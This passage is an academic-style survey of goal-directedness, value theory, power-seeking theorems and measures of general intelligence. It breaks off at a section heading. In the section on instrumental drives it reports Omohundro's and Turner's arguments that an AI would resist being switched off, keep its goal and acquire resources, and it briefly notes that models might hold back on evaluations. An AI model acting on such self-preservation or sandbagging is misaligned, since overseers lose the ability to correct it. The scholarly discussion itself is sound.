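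An algorithm that only sorts variables into decisions and everything else can't show how strongly a system pursues a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, provide a score instead. Its inputs are a causal model, the system's behaviour and a candidate utility function U. For each level of success at U, they find the most random policy that achieves it, to avoid assuming anything more about the system. They then choose whichever of these policies predicts the behaviour best, and compare it with random guessing. For a single decision, where π′ stands for one of these policies, the score is:

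goal-directedness = highest average of [log π′(action) − log(1 / number of actions)]

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best predictor also gives this an 80% chance, and the score is 0.19 in natural logarithms, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, or one bit. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, so it avoids the problem with Wentworth's measure. The score is zero for any goal that the system can't affect.

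When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts behaviour. Somebody has to choose the class, and it can't be too broad. If it includes a utility function that rewards whatever the mouse does, any fixed habit will get the maximum score.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69 for the goal of obtaining it. The score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse succeeds or fails by accident, and always failing is as regular as always succeeding. MacDermott and colleagues note that they could make the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance. The fleeing mouse would then count as trying not to get the cheese, but only if we assume that animals tend to do better than chance at getting what they want.

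### A mouse that plans perfectly badly

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They imagine an observer who knows an agent's policy π, which specifies what the agent would do in every situation. The observer wants to explain π with a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. An explanation fits if p(R) = π.

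Take a mouse that always goes to the cheese. One explanation is that it wants cheese and plans well. R gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, and p picks the action with the higher reward. Another explanation is that the mouse wants to avoid cheese and plans perfectly badly. The reward is now −1 for getting the cheese and +1 for missing it, but the planner picks the action with the lower reward, so the mouse goes to the cheese again. In general, if −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then

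(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

No experiment on the mouse's behaviour can distinguish these explanations. Both predict that the mouse will follow the cheese if the experimenter moves it, and will gnaw through a barrier that blocks the way. The tests in *Discovering Agents* would give the same results under either explanation. *Discovering Agents* can conclude that the mouse wants the cheese only by assuming that agents choose what is best for their goals.

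Simplicity gives little reason to prefer a planner and reward over their reversed versions. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and reversing both adds almost nothing to that length. The version without the minus signs may still be a little shorter, but program lengths depend on the programming language, so such a small difference isn't much to rely on.

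For people, the wrong explanation can be simpler than the right one by an even wider margin. One very simple account is that a person wants nothing and has a planner that produces their actual behaviour regardless of reward. Another is that they are rewarded for doing exactly what they do at each moment, and so never make a mistake. Both are hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible account has to separate the person's wants from their errors, and errors are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such detail makes the sensible account longer, although they present this as a conjecture.

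Which explanation we choose doesn't matter for predicting the mouse, but to help it we need to know whether to bring cheese or take it away. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that if any reward function might be the true one, then whatever a helper does, it will fall short of the best result for some reward function by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Looking inside the agent

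One reply is to penalise explanations that take a long time to compute. This seems to count against the second simple account, because checking every possible action against what a person would do is slow. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that a planner able to read the reward's program could see that it encodes the person's behaviour and run that behaviour directly. The account on which people want nothing doesn't have this delay.

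A better reply is to look at how the agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think she is likely to win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think that he has the better hand. If we could read her program, we might find that it estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above one half, which would suggest that she wants the money. Or it might estimate them from Bob's manner and call when they are below one half, which would suggest that she wants to flatter him.

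Even then, we have to know that the part of the program labelled as her chance of winning represents it, and a brain has no labels. Showing Alice Bob's cards and seeing what she does, as people normally would, wouldn't settle the matter either. The policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument already includes what she would do in that situation, and reversing both her wants and her planning would still fit that policy.

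People nevertheless infer each other's wants every day, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity, which they call normative assumptions. A machine could use some of these, for instance by first treating people as rational apart from random mistakes, then adjusting as it observed systematic ones. Another suggestion is to treat apparent biases as sensible ways of saving mental effort. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

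Inferring the mouse's goal requires only a very modest assumption. It would be perverse to describe the same behaviour by saying that the mouse wants to avoid cheese but unfailingly plans its way to it. Observers can agree to call the cheese its goal whatever they think of cheese or mice. Under this convention, an observer can read a simple agent's ordering off the world reasonably well, provided that the true goal is among those considered.

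The same convention doesn't settle what a smoker wants if he says he wants to quit and then buys another packet. Buying the packet may be a lapse, or he may not mean it when he says he wants to quit. People disagree about which behaviour is a mistake in cases like this. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways, and other research in which people disagreed about which gambles were rational. So the second claim is nearly true of a mouse, but less true of people, because their wants and errors are harder to separate.

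### Goals in language models

Distinguishing wants from abilities is a practical problem with language models, because a model that does a task badly may lack the ability or may not be using it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness in terms of a model's willingness to use abilities it already has. The paper estimates those abilities from subtasks, then measures how far the model uses them on a larger task that requires gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out a plan. A model that stops after one measurement, when it could take many to get an accurate estimate, would count as less goal-directed than its abilities allow.

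This is a sensible way to get evidence about the planner separately from the goal, but it assumes that the model tries its best on the subtasks. If the model held back there too, the researchers would mistake unwillingness for inability. They also set the task themselves, so the result shows how fully a model pursues a goal it is given, not whether it has other goals of its own.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. The researchers first run ordinary capability tests. They then change the environment in controlled ways and set tasks with several goals, including some where one goal is a means to another. To study the internal activity, they use probes, which are small programs trained to extract information from it.

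Probing a model has the same difficulty as reading Alice's program. If a probe can extract a target's position, the model probably has that information, but it may not be using it as a goal. A stronger test would be to change the stored position and see whether the model heads for the new one, as Flint's robot would after a small change to its memory.

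## Whether "better" means anything apart from someone's standard

An observer can work out that a mouse wants cheese without learning whether getting it would be better for the mouse. The third claim is about what is better. Its strong form is that some things are better whatever anyone prefers, and its weak form is that some things are better for almost every preference. Philosophers debated the strong form long before anyone worried about machines, and one useful argument begins with the grammar of the word "good".

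### Good knives and good events

In *Good and Evil*, Geach (1956) divides adjectives into two groups. He calls "red" predicative because a red book is both red and a book. He calls "big" attributive because a big flea isn't both big and a flea; if it were, it would be a big animal, since fleas are animals. He argues that "good" and "bad" are always attributive. If one person sees that a distant object is red and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. They couldn't learn that it is a good car in this way, because neither could find out that it is good separately from its being a car.

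Geach concludes that goodness is still a matter of fact, not taste. He compares "good" with "square of". No single multiplier turns every number into its square, yet each number has a definite square. Likewise, good knives and good stomachs have different qualities, but anyone who knows what a knife is for can find out whether a knife is good. Someone who understands cricket but is bored by it can still recognise a good batting wicket, and we can call a man a good burglar without recommending him. *Peter Geach's Ethics* (Nieswandt, 2018) explains that this argument leads Geach to reject both non-natural realism, which treats goodness as a real property outside the natural world, and expressivism, which treats calling something good as expressing an attitude rather than describing it.

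"Good" therefore needs a kind of thing to apply to, and "event" is too empty a word to supply a standard. Geach thinks it is senseless to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good event. Being stabbed to death is bad for any living creature, but it was a good end for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god. We can also ask whether the murderers acted well or badly.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Goodness and Advice* (1999), extends the argument from kinds to other ways of being good. Something can be good for making cheesecake, good for Alfred, good at chess or good to taste. St Francis was good because he was just and kind, and chocolate is good because it tastes good. If both had a single property of goodness, we could ask which had more of it, but the question makes no sense. Thomson uses this against consequentialism, the theory that people ought to do whatever would make the world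 better than the alternatives would. A football result may be good for one team and bad for the other, but she denies that there is a further question about whether it is just plain good. Almotahari and Hosein argue that consequentialists can't easily escape the problem by talking about good "states of affairs" or "outcomes".

Thomson thinks we can often check whether something is good in a particular way. A good fountain pen doesn't leak, holds enough ink for several pages and has a smooth nib, because these features serve the usual purposes of people who want fountain pens. The standard depends on somebody's purposes, but they needn't be the judge's, so someone who only uses pencils can judge a fountain pen correctly.

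Critics reply that "bad" also has a use that doesn't depend on a kind. A nuclear missile can work perfectly and still be a bad thing. Geach could answer that this means it is bad for people, or that building it was a bad human act. But suppose two possible futures contain entirely different people, and one is full of misery and the other full of happiness. The happy future seems better, yet it may not be better for anyone. The philosopher John Broome argues that living can't be better for a person than never having lived, because if she had never lived, there would be no one for whom that was worse. If he is right, Thomson has to find another way in which the happy future is better, or give up the comparison.

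### The logic of "better than"

Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, argues that anything we say with "good" can be restated with "better than". "It is a good thing you remembered the corkscrew" means that forgetting it would have been worse. Some properties don't reduce to comparisons. Saying that an electron has zero width, for example, means more than saying that nothing is narrower. Broome looks for a similar zero of goodness and doesn't find one that ethics needs. Even for a life without pleasure or pain, which might seem to be worth exactly zero, we can still ask whether it would have been better if nobody had lived it.

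He considers it a matter of logic that betterness is transitive. If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Completeness is the separate requirement that, for any two things, either one is better than the other or they are equally good. A relation can be transitive without being complete, because transitivity applies only when the first two comparisons hold.

Transitivity also needs the standard to stay the same. If A is a better knife than B, and B is a better paperweight than C, nothing follows about A and C. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) therefore treats every comparison as having three parts, as in "X is better than Y with respect to V". V might be creativity, or a list of everything that matters in choosing a career. This makes Broome's logic easier to reconcile with Geach and Thomson than it first appears, because a general logic of "better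 than" can apply to knives, pens and careers without there being one standard for all of them.

It also means the logic can't show whether any standard is independent of people. "Heavier than" and "tastier to Alfred than" are both transitive, but the second depends entirely on Alfred, while the first would be transitive even if nobody existed. Broome makes a similar distinction when he uses the formal structure of economists' preference theory to study betterness, without assuming that satisfying people's preferences is good for them.

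Some philosophers deny that betterness is transitive even when the standard is fixed. Suppose someone can have a year of intense pleasure, or two years of slightly milder pleasure, or four years of pleasure slightly milder than that, and so on. Each step looks like an improvement. But after enough steps the pleasure is barely noticeable, and many people would prefer the original year to millions of years of it. If all these judgements are correct, each option is worse than the next, yet the last is worse than the first, so betterness is not transitive. Broome has to say that at least one of the judgements is mistaken, which is plausible, since people have no experience of pleasures that last for millions of years.

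### Comparable, but neither better nor equal

Completeness is easier to doubt. Chang asks us to compare a cup of coffee with a cup of jasmine tea. Someone may reasonably judge that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea but no better than the coffee. The coffee and the original tea can't then be equally good, because if they were, the more fragrant tea would be better than the coffee.

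Chang thinks the drinker is unlikely to be merely unsure which drink she likes more, because she has tasted both and is the authority on how they taste to her. Many philosophers conclude that two things are incomparable when neither is better and they aren't equal. Chang instead proposes that such things can be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.

Chang argues that two items can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equally good. Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative, and that they weren't equally creative. Now imagine a series of sculptors, from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one she calls Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart was plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang claims that one small improvement in a single respect can't make two very different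 artists incomparable if they were comparable before. She applies this to each step back up the series and concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. She limits the argument to cases where we can weigh one respect against another.

One objection is that similar steps could be used to prove that a single grain of sand is a heap. Perhaps "better" is vague in these cases, as "bald" is for a man with thinning hair. Broome defends a view of this kind in *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (1997). In one of his examples, a government is choosing between preserving a rainforest and exploiting it. Suppose that exploiting it is better if the economic benefits are enormous, and that preserving it is better if they are tiny. For some levels of benefit in between, there may be no definite answer.

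Broome's argument depends on what he calls the collapsing principle, which says that if it is false that Y is better than X, but not false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y. He imagines naming a suburb of Canberra after the greater of two Australians, Exe and Wye. Suppose Wye definitely isn't the greater of the two, but we can't say the same of Exe. Exe should obviously get the suburb, and Broome thinks this can only be because Exe is greater. Suppose also that there is a range of benefits for which it is definitely false that either policy is better. The principle implies that this range has sharp edges, which is hard to believe. If the edges are blurred, the principle implies that it is vague throughout the middle which policy is better.

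The dispute is unsettled. Gustafsson (2018) finds the collapsing principle implausible, and in a later chapter, *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, Broome describes his two supporting arguments as inconclusive. In reply to the vagueness view, Chang argues that hard comparisons leave a real question open even after an arbitrary ruling. We could settle by convention whether a man with thinning hair counts as bald, but not which of two careers is better.

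The dispute also affects how we calculate optimisation power. Suppose the engineer's machine, with its 1,024 equally likely states, ends up in one that is worse than three others and on a par with 60 more. If we count only the states that are definitely at least as good, the share is 4/1,024 and the score is 8 bits. If we also count the 60, the share is 64/1,024 and the score is 4 bits. An ordering with gaps therefore needs a further rule to give a score.

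### Realism and the evolution of values

Value realists think that some things are better or worse independently of what anyone wants. To support this view, Derek Parfit imagined a man in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) who cares about future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt just as much on a Tuesday, and that he will want it to stop when it comes. He hasn't made a factual mistake, and his preferences are consistent, but the choice seems irrational. Parfit concluded that the nature of agony gives everyone a reason to avoid it, whether or not they already want to.

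The example of a man who doesn't care about his future Tuesdays is a good argument for realism because his preference looks defective even though nothing in his other preferences condemns it. Sharon Street, who rejects realism, replied that the example is persuasive partly because we haven't imagined such a person in enough detail. Someone who really didn't care about future Tuesdays would arrange his whole life differently from ours, and she thinks that once we picture that life, we may no longer see a mistake in it. She also explains our reaction in evolutionary terms. Animals that ignored future injuries on one day in seven would have left fewer descendants, so we would expect to find such indifference absurd whether or not it is objectively wrong.

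Street's more general argument, from 2006, starts from the influence of natural selection on human values. Parents who felt strongly that they should protect their children tended to have more surviving children. This explains why people value protecting their children without assuming that doing so is objectively good. A realist can say that selection had no connection with the truth about value, but then it could have led us to that truth only by an extraordinary coincidence. Or the realist can say that selection favoured people who could detect the truth, but then needs to explain how detecting it helped them reproduce. Street thinks the simpler explanation about children is already enough.

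Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, use an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce to show what debunking arguments can establish. Suppose you discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Street's argument likewise shows only that we would have no good reason to trust our beliefs about objective values, not that there are no such values. She prefers constructivism, on which facts about value come from applying some procedure to the attitudes people already have. On this view, different things would be good if we had evolved differently.

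Parfit replied that selection could have favoured a general ability to respond to reasons, which people then used to discover truths that had never helped anyone survive. Mathematics seems to have developed like this, as people who could reason well about practical matters were eventually able to study prime numbers. The comparison helps the realist, but false beliefs about quantities would often have led to failure, and it is less clear that false beliefs about value would have. Dale and Saad mention another reply, that the argument would discredit too many of our other beliefs. A narrower version of the argument avoids this by targeting only some values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for example, argue that evolution undermines egoism but not impartial benevolence, which natural selection gives us little reason to expect.

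No experiment could decide between Parfit and Street. Parfit didn't think that truths about value cause anything, so even if he was right, an observer couldn't use them to predict events. They would be objective, but not objective structure in the sense used here. The strong form of the third claim may therefore be true, but it does little to help anyone predict what a self-improving machine will do.

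### Useful for almost any goal

The weak form is more useful for this purpose. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would share many subgoals unless their designers prevented it. His best-known example is a robot that only wants to win at chess. It can't win if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid that. More computing power and better software would help it win, so it has a reason to acquire computing power and to improve its own software. If someone changed its goal to painting, it would stop trying to win at chess, so by its present standard it has a reason to keep its goal. Almost any other goal would give a robot the same four reasons. Omohundro allowed exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to have a different goal.

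Survival and computing power are useful for chess, painting and most other things, as money is for people, and none of this requires them to be good in themselves. But the reasons to pursue them can conflict with one another, and pursuing them can hinder a goal more than it helps, as when a robot spends all its time acquiring computers and never plays chess.

Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues formalised part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a small decision tree that illustrates the idea, an agent chooses between two branches. On the first, it can then choose any of three end states, A, B or C. The second leads only to D.

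| Branch | End states | Orderings that put one of them first |
|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | 18 of 24 |
| Second | D | 6 of 24 |

If each of the four end states is equally likely to be the one the agent values most, the first branch is best with a probability of three quarters, because it leads to three of them. The agent also does better on average from there. If the values of the end states are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the best of the three averages 0.75, while D averages 0.5. Turner and colleagues define power roughly as how well an agent can do from a given position, averaged over possible goals.

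The proof works by swapping labels. If a ranking puts D first, swapping D with A gives a ranking on which the first branch is best. Swapping D with B or with C also works, so each goal that favours the second branch corresponds to three that favour the first. The general theorem applies when the futures open to an agent after one action include a relabelled copy of those open after another. In that case, however values are assigned to the states, at least as many rearrangements of those values favour the action with more options as favour the other. Being switched off resembles the second branch because it leaves the agent with very few options.

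The assumptions are strong. The agent has to know how its world works and choose perfectly, and the world has to have a finite number of states. The agent must also care about which states it reaches, not how it reaches them. If it valued taking the second branch for its own sake more than it valued any end state, it would take that branch even though the first leads to three end states. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022) later relaxed the requirement of perfect choice, showing that many imperfect ways of choosing have the same tendency, provided that changing a setting can redirect them towards different outcomes.

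The most important assumption is how to count goals. The three-quarters figure assumes that each of the four end states is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, but developers don't pick goals at random. If training makes the agent value D most in nine cases out of ten, the first branch is best in only one case out of ten. The count also depends on which states we distinguish. If the second branch led to nine end states that the agent could choose between, and all 12 were equally likely to be its favourite, the first branch would be best only a quarter of the time. Someone has to supply a distribution over goals, just as measuring optimisation requires someone to supply a reference distribution.

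The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that results like this don't establish that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. Keeping three options instead of one is far from taking control of other people's lives, which might be difficult, risky and useless for most goals that a system actually has. This is a fair criticism of how people use the theorem, but the theorem still holds. For a given set of options and a given distribution over goals, the share of goals that favour each action is a fact that people with different preferences can agree on.

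### An agent that can change itself

For Geach and Thomson, an agent that asks whether a change would make it better has asked an incomplete question. It has to ask whether it would be better at chess, for example, or better for its users. Geach thought that human beings have a standard they can't escape, because everyone has to choose how to act, though he admitted that it is hard to get from the idea of a human being to the idea of a good one. Software may not have even a standard of that kind. A chess program that rewrites itself as a translator may become an excellent translator without becoming a better chess program.

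If some options are on a par, an agent can make itself worse through changes that each look harmless. In Chang's example, someone with the more fragrant tea might swap it for the coffee, since neither is better, and then swap the coffee for the original tea for the same reason. She would then have a worse tea than she started with. An agent that accepts every change that isn't for the worse could become worse in the same way, unless it remembers the options it has given up and refuses anything worse than them.

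If realism is true, an agent's goals could themselves be mistaken. One could then tell a machine to pursue whatever the true moral theory recommends. Dale and Saad point out that choosing this instruction is also a value judgement, so an evolutionary argument that casts doubt on all value judgements would cast doubt on this one too. They add that an AI might change its values after considering such an argument even if the argument is wrong. If constructivists are right, there is no truth about value beyond what the relevant attitudes and procedure produce, but an agent can still find that its present values conflict.

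Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could be brilliant at all three and want only to make paperclips. This is compatible with realism. Even if paperclips are objectively worthless, and any fully rational being would see that and care, a machine might be superb at planning without being fully rational in that sense. If Bostrom is right, a machine that keeps improving its intelligence needn't come to want anything better. Omohundro's reasoning implies that it would usually try to keep the goal it started with.

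The philosopher Nick Land disagrees in his essay "Stupid Monsters". He argues that thinking happens only when something drives it, so a highly intelligent system must have a will to think, and a simple command from outside can't control that will for long. His example is evolution, which shaped human brains to spread genes, yet humans use contraception. He thinks the only real goals are the subgoals Omohundro described, and that the most basic is to become more intelligent.

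Defenders of Bostrom reply that a paperclip maker could want to think for the sake of paperclips. It might spend ages improving its mind and start making them only near the end. Land's argument is stronger for a machine whose goal is in one simple component that scores possible futures while the rest keeps growing. The cleverer parts might develop aims of their own and find ways around the simple one. That could well happen in some designs, but it is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, which concerns what combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which will last.

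Land also thinks more intelligence is good. But even if minds that pursue intelligence tend to outcompete the others, it doesn't follow that the result is better. Weeds outcompete vegetables in an untended garden, but the gardener still has a reason to pull them up.

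## Whether anything can be good at tasks in general

Land and Bostrom disagree about what a highly intelligent machine would want, but both assume that such a machine is possible and would therefore be good at many tasks. The fourth claim is that one capacity raises performance on most tasks. Critics often answer it with the no-free-lunch theorems, mathematical results that seem to show that no method is better than any other when performance is averaged over all tasks.

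### Three drawers

A chest has three drawers in a row, and at least one contains a key. If 1 stands for a drawer with a key and 0 for an empty one, 001 means the only key is in the right-hand drawer. Seven arrangements are possible. A searcher opens one drawer at a time, never opens the same one twice, and stops on finding a key.

| Arrangement | Tries from the left | Tries from the right |
|---|---|---|
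| 001 | 3 | 1 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

Both searches take 11/7 tries on average, or about 1.57. Starting in the middle gives the same result. Whichever drawer the searcher opens first, it contains a key in four of the seven arrangements. In two of the other three, the second drawer opened has one, and in the last, the searcher has to open all three drawers.

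Now suppose the owner always fills the drawers from the right, so that only 001, 011 and 111 ever occur. Searching from the right takes one try every time, while searching from the left takes two on average. Searching from the right saves three tries in total over these arrangements and loses three over the other four, but the losses don't matter because those four never occur.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that gains and losses balance in this way for any search over a finite number of points:

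sum over all f of P(d | f, m, a₁) = sum over all f of P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here f is a problem, which assigns a value to each point, and a₁ and a₂ are any two search algorithms. d is the list of values an algorithm has found, in order, after trying m different points. If all problems count equally, any given list is as likely under one algorithm as under the other, so any score based on the list has the same average for both. An algorithm that always moves downhill will find high peaks as quickly, on average, as one that moves uphill. The theorem also counts the chest with three empty drawers, but including it gives no algorithm an advantage, because every search needs three tries to discover that there is no key.

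A similar result applies to programs that learn from examples. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) explains that, for any given level of error, all learning algorithms make that much error in the same number of possible situations. So the algorithms have the same spread of results as well as the same average, just as every search of the chest takes one try in four cases, two tries in two cases and three tries in one case.

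The 1997 theorem counts tries and ignores computing time. It covers only algorithms that learn about a problem by trying points, so it doesn't apply to a searcher who has read a note from the owner. Its most important condition is that all problems get equal weight. Igel and Toussaint use a sharper version in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*. In this version, all algorithms tie over a set of problems exactly when shuffling the points of any problem in the set always gives a problem in the set. The seven arrangements meet this condition, because rearranging the drawers' contents always produces one of the seven. The owner's three don't, because swapping the outer drawers turns 001 into 100.

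Very few sets of problems meet this condition. The seven arrangements form 127 different sets, and only 7 of them qualify. With ten drawers, the share is below one in 10³⁰⁰. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* concludes that anyone interested in only some problems can almost certainly expect a "Free Appetizer", if not a free lunch. However, this count treats all sets of problems as equally likely, which is no easier to justify than treating all problems as equally likely. A better reason to expect differences between algorithms is that practical problems tend to lack this symmetry, as Igel and Toussaint also argue. For example, neighbouring points on a map of a mountain range usually have similar heights, and shuffling the points would destroy that pattern.

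A pattern doesn't by itself favour any algorithm. Wolpert and Macready stress that someone has to know the pattern and choose an algorithm that fits it. A searcher who knows only that the owner fills the drawers from one end should try both ends before the middle, but on her first chest she has no reason to start from the left rather than the right. After a few chests she could learn the owner's habit, if the owner keeps to it. General ability therefore requires both regularity in the tasks and a method suited to finding it.

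### Scoring an agent in every possible world

If some tasks must count for more than others, the obvious difficulty is choosing the weights. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, propose to do it by simplicity. They define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = sum over all μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

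The score is written Υ, the Greek letter upsilon. The agent, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of observations, rewards and earlier actions. The environment, μ, is a similar rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward the agent could receive next. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for correctly guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the agent does best by always guessing one, which is right half the time. The goal is part of the environment, because the environment determines what earns a reward.

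V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter cap the total at 1, which lets them compare environments that go on for ever. E is the set of all environments that meet this limit and that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the weight.

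Legg and Hutter base these weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Given the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Weighting performance this way rewards agents that look for simple patterns. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complicated environment among infinitely many. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. Nobody can calculate the exact scores, because no program can compute K for every environment.

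*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the formula. The objection matters because the formula relies on the razor alone to choose the tasks. Legg and Hutter themselves describe a game in which the razor fails. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. After twelve rounds the intelligent answer is yes, but the man will shoot whoever says yes in the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter reply that intelligence means doing what is most likely to succeed given the evidence, even if it sometimes fails.

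### Choosing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so Legg and Hutter need a reference machine, a fixed computer that can run any program given enough time and memory. They argue that the choice of machine hardly matters, because any such machine can simulate any other. If the simulating program is 100 bits long, switching machines adds at most 100 bits to K for any environment.

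A fixed number of extra bits makes little difference when measuring how far a long file can be compressed. But the formula weights each environment by 2^(−K), so 100 extra bits divide an environment's weight by 2¹⁰⁰. An environment that barely affects the score when K is defined using one machine can therefore dominate it when K is defined using another.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how extreme the effect can be. Their example includes a world that gives the maximum reward forever if the agent's first action is to do nothing, and no reward otherwise. On a suitable reference machine, this world has such a short program that it gets 99.9% of the weight. Any agent that starts by doing nothing, including one that never does anything, then scores at least 0.999, while any other agent scores at most 0.001.

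In general, for every computable policy, meaning every policy a program could carry out, there is a reference machine that puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter designed, weighs every computable explanation of its past and picks the action with the highest expected reward. By definition, it gets the top score when its own reference machine is used for scoring. But with a different machine, it can score close to zero while some other agent scores close to 1.

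Two attempts to rule out such machines as unnatural have failed. Hutter suggested accepting only machines that can simulate a standard one with a short program, and vice versa. But Leike and Hutter consider a machine biased strongly enough to keep AIXI following a chosen policy as long as it expects at least about a thousandth of the maximum reward. They calculate that this machine can simulate the standard one with a program of only about 10 bits. Simulating the biased machine on the standard one takes a longer program, though not much longer if the favoured policy is simple. Someone also still has to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried to identify the natural machines by finding a stable probability distribution over all machines, based on how easily they simulate one another, but no such distribution exists. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

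Prediction is much less sensitive to the choice of machine. A predictor that uses the same weights to forecast a fixed computable sequence makes a limited number of mistakes, and changing the machine adds at most a fixed number. Its guesses don't affect what comes next, so it can learn from each mistake. An agent may never find out what its other options would have led to, and one wrong action may end all its chances of reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that making AIXI explore more can reduce the damage from bad starting assumptions. But exploration doesn't repair the measure, since it can't help in a world where the first action determines all later reward. Exploration can also be dangerous. Leike and Hutter describe one exploring agent that must sometimes take actions it expects to be extremely harmful.

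### How simple is the actual world?

The rigged machines work by giving enormous weight to worlds that nobody has reason to think are real. An alternative is to look at the regularities in real tasks. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) do this for machine-learning data in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. If every string of bits of a given length is equally likely, fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by 10 bits or more. They prove that when a large dataset has random labels, no model of limited size can do much better than guessing. But real datasets are far more compressible than random ones. A trained model that gives the correct labels high probabilities can be used to store them in less space, and for most of the datasets they tested this saved a lot of space, even counting the model itself.

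The regularities also carry over between very different subjects. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into an image with each entry as a pixel. They trained a small neural network of a type designed for photographs on these images. Such networks are designed to use patterns like nearby pixels belonging together. Those patterns meant nothing in these images, but the network still performed well. Goldblum and colleagues attribute nearly all of this performance to a general preference for simple solutions.

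They found the same preference in language models. GPT-3, released in 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and its larger versions favoured simple sequences more strongly. Even GPT-2 models with random settings, before any training, tended to produce simple repeating patterns, so that preference can't have come from training data. It might still come partly from the researchers who designed the models, since they would have dropped designs that didn't work on the tasks they cared about.

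Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems are no argument against automating machine learning or science. They calculate that if someone tested 100 million models on the same 20,000 examples and chose the best, its error on new examples would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its test error. This shows that the test is accurate, but not that any of the models is good, and with random labels they would all be bad. Wolpert argues in a later paper, summarised in Finadium's *“No Free Lunch” algos*, that without some assumption about the problems, choosing the model that did worst in such a test works as well as choosing the one that did best. The usual method therefore works in practice because of a fact about the world, not because logic guarantees it.

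The evidence for this fact is good, but it comes from datasets that people collected because they expected to find something to learn in them. The results therefore show that the tasks people care about have much structure in common, not that the world as a whole does. That narrower result is more useful for the fourth claim. The choice of reference machine also matters less here. If a dataset's labels take 100,000 bits to store and a model reduces that to 30,000, switching to a programming language that adds a few hundred bits won't change the conclusion.

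### Chollet and the octopus

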